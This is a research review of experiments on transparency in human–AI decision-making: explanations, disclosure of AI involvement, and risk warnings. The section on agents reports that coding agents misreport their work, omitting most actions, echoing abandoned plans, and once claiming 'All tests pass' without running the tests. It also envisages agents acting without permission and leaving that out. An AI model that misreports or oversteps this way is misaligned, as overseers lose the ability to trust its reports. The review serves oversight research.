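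Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the inconsistencies at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Still, the result fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers often notice contradictions.

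People who can check sources often don't. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources available but didn't open them. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the people who choose to open sources and those who don't. Even participants who opened a source answered incorrectly most of the time when Theta was wrong.

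Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, a reader needs a claim she can compare with something outside the explanation, the knowledge to make the comparison, and a way to make it with less effort than solving the problem herself. For example, a radiologist can check "irregular edge, larger than last year" if she can open last year's scan with one click, but she can't check "the pattern resembles confirmed cases" because she can't see those cases.

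People can verify an answer even when the stated reasoning doesn't faithfully reflect the model's internal process. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board because it used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it. This was possible because the text contained a false claim that the participant could look up. Faithfulness matters when an unfaithful argument would leave out the cause of an error. The radiologist could confirm every statement about the edge of the spot and still not learn that the program was responding to the portable machine.

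Reasoning traces can also be too long to check. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small reasoning model that generated more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average for mathematical questions. They used another language model to divide traces into labelled phases, with summaries that readers could open to see the original text. The 18 participants understood the reasoning better and with less effort when they used these interactive displays than when they read the raw text. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the traces were faithful, and readers who understand a model's strategy may still miss that its answer is wrong. But because the displays keep the original text available, readers can find hesitations that a summary would have left out.

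At the hospital, researchers could test the two explanations directly by giving every radiologist a short reason with each flag. Half would get reasons they can check against the scan, and half would get reasons of the same length and tone that they can't check. Some flags in both groups would be wrong. If reasons work mainly by persuasion, the two groups should accept about equally many wrong flags. If they work by verification, the radiologists with checkable reasons should reject more of the wrong flags without rejecting more of the right ones. The researchers would also need to include wrong flags whose stated reasons are true, because checking the reasons won't expose those.

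## Testing transparency about agency

In the opening example, the hospital's notice about agency disclosed the AI's involvement, purpose and autonomy at once. A radiologist who becomes more cautious after reading the notice might be reacting to any of them. An experiment on agency is easier to interpret if it tells participants the answer to only one of the following questions.

| Question | Example at the hospital | Who or what participants may come to trust more or less |
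|---|---|---|
| Is an AI present? | "An AI system set this flag." | The AI |
| What is it trying to do, and for whom? | "The hospital runs the system to shorten the waiting list." | The AI and the hospital |
| Did a person use one? | "I wrote this letter with the help of AI," signed by the radiologist | The radiologist |
| What has it done on its own? | "Overnight, the system moved 14 scans down the queue." | The AI |

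Andrada and colleagues use "agency" to mean the user's capacity to act, but *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a survey measure of how capable a partner seems of acting and taking responsibility. A paper may therefore report "higher agency" without having disclosed anything about an AI's goals or autonomy.

### Is an AI present?

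*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people cooperate less with bots that reveal they are bots. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. About half played against a person and half against a learning algorithm called S++. In each half, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misinformed others, so that they could separate the effect of being a bot from the effect of being called one.

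Participants cooperated slightly more with bots (46% of the time) than with humans (41%). But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. When bots revealed that they were bots, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which cancelled their advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as a human made essentially no difference.

Some of the gap may come from how the bots reacted to participants. When its partner defects, S++ lowers its expectations and becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell further when participants knew it was a bot, so those participants may eventually have faced a less cooperative partner. The early rounds give clearer evidence of the label's effect on participants. The label had no detectable effect in the first round, but it reduced cooperation in the second and third, even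 after the researchers accounted for how often the partner had cooperated.

Later experiments suggest that the penalty depends on the situation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group, and told some participants that the fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, the 236 participants chose how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which grew by half and was then split equally. Contributions did not differ significantly between the labels, and a statistical test indicated that any difference was smaller than five tokens. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, labelling the bots also made no significant difference to the group's wealth or satisfaction.

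However, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found a clear penalty for players identified as AI. Their 2,234 participants bargained in threes over 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Humans made every decision, but the screen identified each opponent as "Human" or "AI". In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from getting a smaller share of the deals they joined.

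Mutzner and colleagues suggest that their label made no difference because participants saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had contributed what. The games also differ in whether a player can single out the AI. A bargainer can offer less to the AI and more to someone else, but a person who puts less into a shared pot also leaves less money for the other humans. A label may therefore matter more when people can direct their response at the labelled player.

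In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Wang and colleagues, 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a human or a language model before each decision, and knew which it was. They cooperated about as often with a model instructed to be fair as with other humans, but less often with one instructed to be selfish or purely cooperative. The fair model persuaded more people to agree to cooperate than human partners did, but people then broke those agreements more often. Knowing that the partner was artificial may therefore still have reduced cooperation, with the model's skill in conversation making up for the loss.

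### What is it trying to do, and for whom?

People who learn that their partner is a machine may also wonder who gets the money it earns. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 omitted this information. They then ran an experiment in which 899 people repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the person choosing.

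| What participants learned about their partner | How often they shared |
|---|---|
| A human | 29.9% |
| A machine whose earnings go to another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine whose earnings go to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with nothing said about its earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine whose earnings go to nobody | 9.4% |

Participants who were told nothing about the machine's earnings behaved much like those who were told that the machine kept them. An experiment that labels partners only "human" or "bot" may therefore lead participants to believe that no person is worse off when the bot gets less money. Part of what looks like prejudice against machines could be a reasonable response to that belief. But participants still shared less with a machine that earned money for a person than with a person directly, so the belief doesn't explain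 the whole difference.

Godazgar and colleagues tested a related description and found little effect. Some participants read that AI players acted independently, and others read that they acted on behalf of a human. The label cost players £0.160 per round with the first description and £0.148 with the second. The estimate was slightly too imprecise to rule out the small difference the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The two studies are compatible, because "acts independently" describes how much autonomy an AI has and may leave people guessing about who benefits.

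An AI may also have aims that its user would want to know about, such as pleasing the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect compared with no banner, perhaps because chatbot users already assume this. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the type of trust, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

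Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence. Their evidence that warnings don't reduce influence is weaker than the title suggests. The warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, and the margin of error extends to 0.19, so the true effect could be as large as the effect on trust. The warning is also partly about reliability, since people learn from it that the chatbot may endorse a mistake. To study agency alone, researchers could tell participants that the developers designed the chatbot to take the user's side, without mentioning errors.

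### Did a person use one?

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments on how disclosing the use of AI affects trust. Participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. In every experiment, those who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy. They explain in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article for general readers, that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating.

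The thirteen experiments measure trust in whoever discloses the use of AI. A student who learns that a professor marked her essay with AI may trust the professor less but still think that the AI marks well, perhaps even better than the professor. The experiments therefore don't directly show whether disclosure lowers trust in an AI, and they provide even less evidence about whether people would follow its advice.

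Other work supports the distinction. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Rae, which found that labelling a text's creator as an AI user did not change readers' trust in the quality of the text but made the creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. A researcher who measured only trust in the text would have reported no effect of disclosure.

Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty goes beyond a general dislike of algorithms. It persisted when disclosure was mandatory and when people already knew that AI was involved. It was smaller among people who liked technology or considered AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

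Disclosing AI use may still be better than keeping quiet about it, because trust falls further when a third party exposes the use, according to Schilke and Reimann. This matters less if exposure is unlikely, as it may be when readers have only the text to go on. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people read unlabeled posts, some of which an AI had revised. They identified the revised posts with 49% accuracy, about as well as by guessing, and revision had no detectable effect on how trustworthy they found a post. Any loss of trust in that setting would therefore have had to come from the disclosure.

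Follow-up studies disagree about how widely the penalty applies. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar penalties for news work but both positive and negative effects in advertising, and notes that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. It concludes that not all disclosures create a dilemma between honesty and trust. About two-thirds of its participants preferred the detailed version, but this preference doesn't show that detailed disclosure increases trust.

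Akpinar and colleagues report that disclosure raised trust in all three types of research abstract they tested: written by a human, written by a language model, and edited by a model. Their 69 participants all had some background in machine learning or related fields. Half were told the source of each abstract, and the other half had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust was higher among those who were told for human-written abstracts (0.78 versus 0.38) and edited ones (0.83 versus 0.28), but practically the same for abstracts written entirely by a model (0.54 versus 0.51). The guessing group also doesn't represent ordinary readers well, because the task invited them to be suspicious of everything they read. The result suggests that readers can trust a text more when they know its source than when they are wondering about it, which doesn't contradict Schilke and Reimann.

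The choice of control group matters for the same reason. In most experiments the alternative to disclosure is silence, but it could also be a denial. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that people may be suspicious of the claim "I didn't use AI" when they can't check it, and so punish it more than non-use they can observe. An experiment that compares "I used AI" with "I used no AI" could therefore underestimate the penalty for disclosure.

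Outside experiments, the person who used the AI usually decides what to disclose. Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described disclosure in academic papers as an honour system, because nobody verifies it. Some preferred to "keep it high level" because they worried about what readers would think.

### What has it done on its own?

The same problem is more acute with AI agents that carry out long tasks. A coding agent may read files, change them and run commands for an hour while its user does something else. The user then reads the agent's own summary of the work.

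For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of cooperating agents. When asked about transparency, some talked about telling users what a system cannot do, and others talked about open-source code or diagrams of how the agents communicate. Several wanted a log of what each agent had done, and one said it should show what information an agent fetched, which tool it picked and why, and how the agents interacted.

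The builders also disagreed about the audience. Developers need to see the inner workings to find faults, but several interviewees thought a summary would serve ordinary users better. The catch-22 in the title comes from one builder, who observed that transparency is crucial for long-term trust but that prospective customers first want proof that the system works. These interviews can help us decide what a display might contain, but they can't show which display would help anyone catch an agent's mistakes.

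Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' stated plans and final reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 recorded sessions with developers. The average report mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. When another language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it recovered about a fifth of them.

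The first figure sounds worse than it is, because a typical session had 59 actions, a typical report made four claims, and few developers want to hear about every file an agent opened. The measure also weights reading a file the same as deleting one. For oversight, it would be more useful to know how often reports leave out actions the user would have wanted to approve.

Some reports also made claims that the log did not support. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common this is, because the language model they used to check claims agreed with a human coder only 56% of the time and accepted the agents' claims far too often. They acknowledged this and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

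They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern is built into their measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report has in common with the plan is also in the log, so the report cannot score as closer to the plan. The highest possible score rises as the agent departs from its plan. Stronger evidence is that where agents departed the most, their reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the actual work. Even so, the comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show that a report misdescribed a particular step.

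When experimenters test disclosure about agents, the agent writes the report about itself, a problem that did not arise with accuracy figures. As with unfaithful reasoning, a fluent report may leave out what the reader needed to know. If researchers compare two agents that each write their own report, they can't tell whether people responded to what the agents did or to how well the agents described it.

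One solution is to use recorded sessions, including a few in which the agent did something without permission and left it out of its own report. Some participants could read the agent's report, and others a report of the same length that the researchers had written from the log. Researchers could then count how many people in each group approve the work in those few sessions. Giving people the full log is probably not enough, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found basic logs cumbersome to check. A better interface in those studies improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

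### The trustee, the quality and the wording

Many of the disagreements above come from three design choices. The first is whom or what participants are asked to trust. Suppose a radiologist's letter tells a patient, "I wrote this letter with the help of AI." The patient could lose trust in the radiologist, the letter, the program or the hospital, and researchers can't tell which from a question about "trust" in general. The questionnaire should ask about each one separately, and the paper's title should specify which one the reported result concerns.

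The quality of the work should also be the same in every condition. If one group reads a human's letter labelled "human" and another reads a program's letter labelled "AI", any difference could come from the writing. Showing everyone the same letter solves this. Quality is harder to keep constant in live interactions because a partner may respond to how people treat it, as the S++ bots showed. Mutzner and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving their bots fixed strategies. Godazgar and colleagues used human players under every label and didn't tell them their own labels, though a player who keeps receiving low offers may still start to bargain differently.

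Finally, the wording of a label can itself affect how people respond. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of a meta-analysis of 440 effects, reports that people responded on average 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to humans. The gap was 0.83 for "AI robots" but only 0.17 for "AI systems". The word alone may not explain this difference, since only 13 of the effects concerned robots and those studies may have differed in other ways. Still, an experimenter who writes "robot" in one study and "system" in another should not assume that the two labels disclose the same thing.

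Some labels also add a judgement to the disclosure. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. In research it cites, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only identified AI content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. A warning such as "This may mislead you" is about reliability or risk and could apply equally to a human's work, so it doesn't disclose agency as "Made with AI" does.

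Labels can affect items that don't carry them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which unlabelled items gained credibility when others nearby had a warning. It also cites an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only if participants believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles. Researchers should therefore report whether each participant saw one kind of item or both.

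For the radiologist's letter, a researcher could send every patient the same text and vary only the last sentence. One group would read "I wrote this letter with the help of AI", and another "An AI system helped to write this letter", which discloses the same fact in different words. A third group would read an equally long sentence about the hospital's opening hours. If the first two groups trust the radiologist equally, but less than the third group does, the disclosure is probably responsible. If the first two groups differ in trust, part of the effect comes from the wording.

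## Testing transparency about risk

A patient who knows that AI helped to write a letter, and even how often the program makes mistakes, still doesn't know what would happen if the letter were wrong. A wrong dose might do harm, for example, while a misspelt street name would not.

Safety engineers often use "risk" to cover both the probability of a harm and its severity. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), for example, quotes an ISO standard that defines risk as the combination of the two. In this report, the probability counts as reliability instead, so that experimenters can vary it separately from the severity.

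### Two aids that are wrong equally often

Suppose one decision aid sorts holiday photos and another calculates drug doses. Each is wrong 5% of the time. An error causes a loss of 1 unit with the photo aid and 100 units with the dose aid. With either aid, the user can spend 2 units on a check that catches every error.

Without checks, errors cause an average loss of 0.05 units per answer with the photo aid and 5 units with the dose aid. A careful user therefore checks only the dose aid. But both screens would show the same accuracy line, "right 95% of the time", so a user who saw nothing else couldn't tell which aid to check.

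Checking the dose aid is worthwhile only if the aid is wrong more than 2% of the time, so its error rate matters to the decision to check. The photo aid's error rate doesn't, because checking an answer is more trouble than the error it might prevent, even if every answer is wrong. If a study found that accuracy figures had no effect on how often people checked the photo aid, that would not show that people had misunderstood the figures.

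This calculation assumes that users care only about the average loss. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse. If the dose aid were wrong only 1% of the time, its errors would cause an average loss of 1 unit, less than the 2 units lost by checking. A risk-averse user might still accept the loss of 2 units to rule out a loss of 100, and experimenters shouldn't score that as a mistake. The losses may also fall on different people, since a pharmacist spends time on the check while a patient suffers the overdose.

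The usual scoring of appropriate reliance does not account for this, because it counts every wrong decision equally. A radiologist who learns how harmful a missed tumour is may sensibly send on more of the scans the program did not flag. Most of those scans will show no tumour, so her disuse score will rise.

### What a risk message discloses

Researchers and companies use "risk" for messages with quite different contents.

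| Message | Example at the hospital | What the radiologist learns |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | The error rate is not zero |
| Specific limit | "The program often misses tumours behind the heart." | Where errors are likely |
| Severity and bearer of harm | "A missed tumour may go untreated until next year's scan." | What an error would do, and to whom |
| Environmental uncertainty | "The patient moved during the scan." | The program may have worked from poor information |

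Only the message about severity is about risk in the strict sense. The other three are about reliability, and the general disclaimer is only a vague statement about it. Many disclaimers also include an instruction, such as "check important information", so an experiment that uses such a disclaimer may test the instruction as much as the disclosure.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* distinguishes environmental uncertainty from a system's confidence, which are easy to confuse. Environmental uncertainty is doubt about the conditions a system takes into account, while confidence is the system's estimate of how likely its final advice is to be correct. In the earlier example of the guard, the wind report was two hours old, but the software can still be highly confident if the drone would be the better choice in any wind. Even with perfect information, its confidence can be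 low if the drone and the wheeled robot suit the task almost equally well.

A guard who reads that the wind report is old has to work out whether it matters. With a confidence figure, he doesn't have to work that out, but he doesn't learn what to look into. Neither message mentions the people on the footpath. According to the same paper, information about environmental uncertainty has sometimes helped people in vehicle-control studies accept more correct advice, but they also saw the system's reasons.

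### Whether warnings reduce reliance on wrong advice only

A good warning would make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments where participants played doctors and sorted pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled each picture. It was always wrong about one type of sample, so 10 of its 60 recommendations were wrong.

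In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. They followed the wrong advice 13% of the time after reading "20% wrong", 20% after "80% correct" and 29% with no figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the two groups given a figure did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the later trials with the AI.

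In the second experiment (198 people), a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes roughly halved how often participants followed wrong advice. In the third (243 people), the same warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Participants who had the AI and the warning got 32% of the samples wrong, while those who worked without AI got 4% of the same samples wrong.

People also kept making some of the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never had AI help, while unwarned participants did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning helped, but the direct test is to compare the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ significantly.

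The second and third experiments also come close to a test of severity. Vicente and Matute expected people to resist wrong advice more when following it meant missing a sick patient than when it meant a false alarm. They found no reliable difference, but the instructions didn't state how serious either mistake would be, and participants may not have thought about it.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used harder tasks. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, a language model. For one group, the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A control group saw the advice without the disclaimer.

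In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments with 131 people, who classified abstract shapes or distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones. The supposed AI advice was correct about 90% of the time at first, became much worse, then recovered. Everyone read that errors might occur. One group also read that human intuition is useful for spotting errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

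| Experiment | Followed wrong advice: no warning | Followed wrong advice: warning | Followed right advice: no warning | Followed right advice: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Vicente and Matute, general warning | 30% | 17% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Vicente and Matute, general warning repeated | 35% | 32% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
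| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | 56% | 44% | 66% | 71% |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | 32% | 21% | 47% | 39% |
| Peters and Scharlau, instruction to be cautious | 46% | 44% | 86% | 85% |

The percentages are comparable only within a row. Bo and colleagues counted only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, and the jar figures include only people who adopted the advice almost completely. Peters and Scharlau's figures include cases where people would have agreed with the advice anyway.

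Warnings reduced reliance on wrong advice in several of these experiments, and none found a significant fall in how often people followed correct advice. These results do not yet show that warnings make people more discerning, because anyone can sort the tissue samples by looking at them, so a warned participant who ignored the AI lost nothing. Researchers need a task where people depend on the advice to test whether a warning also makes them less likely to follow correct advice.

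The logic questions were such a task, since people working alone got only 36% of them right. The disclaimer worked well on these questions, but there were only two, so the result may not hold for others. In the jar task, people fully adopted both good and bad advice less often, though only the drop for bad advice was statistically significant. Peters and Scharlau compared each person's performance with and without advice. Cautioned participants gained slightly less from right advice, and the caution did not clearly protect them from wrong advice.

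### Detailed warnings and trust

Peters and Scharlau's instruction did not detectably change trust ratings, but a much longer message can. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults the same five chatbot conversations about health. The only warning 116 of them saw was the usual line "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models, giving an example of a bad answer to a health question and explaining what was wrong with it.

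Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the line. Trust was lower still when the cards came from a list of risks specific to public health instead of a general list. Adding cards on how language models produce such errors had no clear further effect.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. But confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 against 3.97), a difference that could be due to chance. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but had no detectable effect on the preference for chatbots as companions.

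People who got the cards also had to wait five seconds at each one, rate its importance and write down their thoughts. This extra reflection could have lowered trust by itself, and a control group that did the same exercise with cards on another subject would have tested this. Everyone received some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show what "AI can make mistakes" does compared with no warning.

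Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people followed right or wrong advice. They argue that people with health questions often can't verify an answer, so the more relevant decision is whether to ask a chatbot at all. Their argument is reasonable, but the study leaves open whether the drop in trust was an improvement or an overreaction.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers to medical questions, some of which had disclaimers. The disclaimers were not consistently related to whether people would seek a second opinion. This is weak evidence for or against an effect of disclaimers, because the answers with and without them also differed in accuracy and tone.

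### Raising the stakes is not disclosing them

Some experiments that seem to be about risk change what people stand to lose instead of what they know about the risk. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with AI advice that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild and could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy was too low. The other group read that it was life-threatening, saw an on-screen warning, and could lose £4.50 if they missed a stricter accuracy requirement.

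People in the high-stakes group took longer to decide and followed more of the wrong advice, although their trust ratings were about the same. Johnson suggests that pressure may have led people who doubted their own judgement to defer to the AI. The description of the disease disclosed how severe an error would be, but the larger bonus raised the actual stakes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

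Ebinger and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. Their 40 participants used a self-driving system in a simulator, once in sunshine and once in heavy rain. On the rainy drive, the car also swerved slightly a few times, and participants believed that half of their pay depended on how they drove. They trusted the system less, took over the controls more often and watched the road more. But they saw no message about risk, and the swerves were evidence about the car's reliability. The rainy drive also always came second, so the order of the drives may have affected the results.

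There is much less evidence on transparency about risk than on the other kinds. None of these experiments varied only what people knew about the severity of harm, and none tested whether it matters who would be harmed. Johnson's comes closest, but it had only 52 participants, whereas Yin and colleagues tested the effects of stated accuracy on thousands of people. The gap matters in practice because the EU's AI Act already requires the makers of high-risk systems to disclose known risks.

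Researchers could fill this gap by keeping the stakes the same and varying only what participants know about them. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases. An error costs participants 1 point of their bonus in half of the cases and 100 points in the rest, and a check that catches every error costs 2 points. One group sees the cost of an error before each case, and the other knows only that the average is 50.5 points.

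People who can't see how many points an error would lose in each case do best to check every answer, because an unchecked answer loses about 2.5 points on average. Checking all 100 cases uses 200 points. People who see the possible losses can check only the 50 cases where an error would lose the most, which uses 100 points, and lose an average total of 2.5 more through errors in the other 50. The display could thus cut their losses by nearly half without changing the aid's accuracy or the stakes. To study the effect of telling people who bears the harm, researchers could deduct the points for errors from another participant's bonus in both groups, and tell only one group that they were doing so.

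## Changing one kind of transparency at a time

Telling one group how many points an error would cost is an unusually clean manipulation, because the number reveals little about anything else. Most displays are harder to isolate. Suppose researchers want to know whether reasons help radiologists catch wrong flags. Half of the radiologists see only the flag, and the other half also see "irregular edge, larger than last year". Besides knowing the reason, the second half may differ from the first in other ways:

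- They may think the program is more accurate, because it seems to have looked closely.
- They have more text to read.
- They spend longer on each scan and may notice more for themselves.
- They get help with the task, since the program has already compared the scan with last year's.

Any of these could change how many wrong flags they accept. A manipulation leaks when it changes something besides what the experimenter meant to vary. The result is confounding, where two possible causes change together and nobody can tell which produced the effect.

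### When reasons suggest accuracy

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, found direct evidence of a leak. Students decided whether to close a school, which was the right decision if at least 6 inches of snow fell. Each student saw ten forecasts from a fictional service that gave only a number, and ten from another that also showed raw data, such as temperature, air pressure and a map of the storm. Both services led to the right decision 70% of the time in some groups and 90% in others.

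In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so the data could not help anyone spot an error. But when Short asked the 202 students which service had been more accurate, 55% chose the one with raw data and 19% chose the one without. Most of the 161 students in the second experiment also chose the service with raw data. The thesis gives their share as 63% in its text, but its table of responses implies 80%. In this experiment, unlike in the first, the raw data matched the snow that later fell, so students could reasonably have given the service credit for it.

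In both experiments, students also gave higher trust ratings to individual forecasts that came with raw data. They may have valued seeing the data, or they may have believed the service was better.

In 2018, the political scientists Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey described the same problem in survey experiments. If a survey calls an imaginary country a democracy, respondents also change their beliefs about other things, such as where the country is. They say two conditions have information equivalence if people's beliefs differ about the feature under study but not about the background. Short's two services lacked it, because the raw data changed what students believed about accuracy.

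Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a hospital is deciding whether to show radiologists the program's reasons, the experiment should include any false impression of accuracy the reasons give, because that impression will also arise in practice. If the question is whether reasons help radiologists judge individual flags, the same impression confounds the result.

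### Keeping the background the same

The simplest remedy is to give both groups the information that one of them would otherwise guess. For example, a study could tell every radiologist that the program correctly sorted 900 of the last 1,000 scans, whether or not she will see its reasons. The group that sees reasons then has less cause to infer that the program is more accurate than that.

This doesn't always work, because people may doubt the figure or revise it as they see the program make mistakes. Researchers should ask both groups afterwards how accurate they think the program is. If the answers differ, the reasons have still affected how reliable people believe the program to be. The result also applies only to people who know the program's record, and reasons might matter more or less to those who don't.

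The advice should also be the same in every condition. Each of Short's services had its own set of ten forecasts. Of the two services that were right 70% of the time, the one with raw data predicted exactly 6 inches twice, and the other did so once. Students followed a forecast less often the closer it was to 6 inches. In the first experiment, students made fewer correct decisions with raw data than without it, but this may be partly because the forecasts with raw data were slightly harder. Showing the same forecasts to everyone, with raw data for half of the students, would have ruled that out.

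### Placebo explanations

Even when beliefs and advice are matched, one group still has more to read. Eiband and co-workers tested a way to control for this in 2019, using a system that recommended food to 30 people. Some saw no explanation, others a real one, and others a "placebic" one, which had the form of an explanation but no information. Trust was about as high with the placebo as with the real explanation. Three groups drawn from 30 people are too small to establish that the two work equally well, but the result shows why a comparison with no text isn't enough.

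A placebo for the radiologists might read "features of this image, compared with other scans". It is as long as "irregular edge, larger than last year" but applies to every scan, so it can't help anyone judge a particular flag. With three groups, researchers can measure the effect of having any text by comparing the placebo with the bare flag, and the effect of the reason's content by comparing the real reason with the placebo.

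If a placebo is obviously empty, readers may get annoyed and distrust the program, which would make the real reason look better than it is. If it sounds impressive, it may change how accurate the program seems, as a real reason can. Researchers can check for both problems by asking a few people beforehand how accurate the program seems with each text.

Short's two experiments come close to a placebo test, since students could use the same symbols to spot a wrong forecast in one experiment but not in the other. In the second experiment, unlike the first, students made about as many correct decisions with raw data as without it. We would expect this if having to interpret data hurt students' decisions but useful data helped make up for that. But the difference in accuracy between the experiments was not statistically significant, different students took part in each, and several students found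 the symbols confusing. In a better test, researchers would teach all students what the symbols mean and then randomly assign them to the two versions.

### Crossing two kinds

Researchers can study two kinds of transparency together with a factorial design, which tests every combination. A study of reasons and confidence figures would have four groups, shown reasons, confidence figures, both or neither. The table gives invented results for the share of wrong flags that radiologists accept in each group.

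| | No confidence figure | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 50% | 40% |
| Reason | 44% | 24% |

Reasons lower the share by 6 percentage points without a confidence figure and by 16 points with one, an average of 11. The 10-point difference between these effects is the interaction, which is how much the effect of one kind of transparency depends on whether the other is present. It might arise because a low confidence figure prompts radiologists to check the reason.

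A stacked design would leave out the group that sees a confidence figure without a reason. Researchers would see the share fall from 50% to 44% to 24% and attribute the second drop, of 20 points, to the confidence figure. They would not discover that showing the figure alone lowers the share by only 10 points.

Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. With four equal groups, the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect, so researchers need four times as many participants to measure it equally precisely. A small factorial experiment that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

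Crossing two displays doesn't stop either one from changing beliefs it wasn't meant to change. If reasons make the program seem more accurate, they may do so whether or not a confidence figure appears beside them. Researchers still need to match participants' beliefs about accuracy across conditions and include a placebo.

### Two hundred missions with a fallible aid

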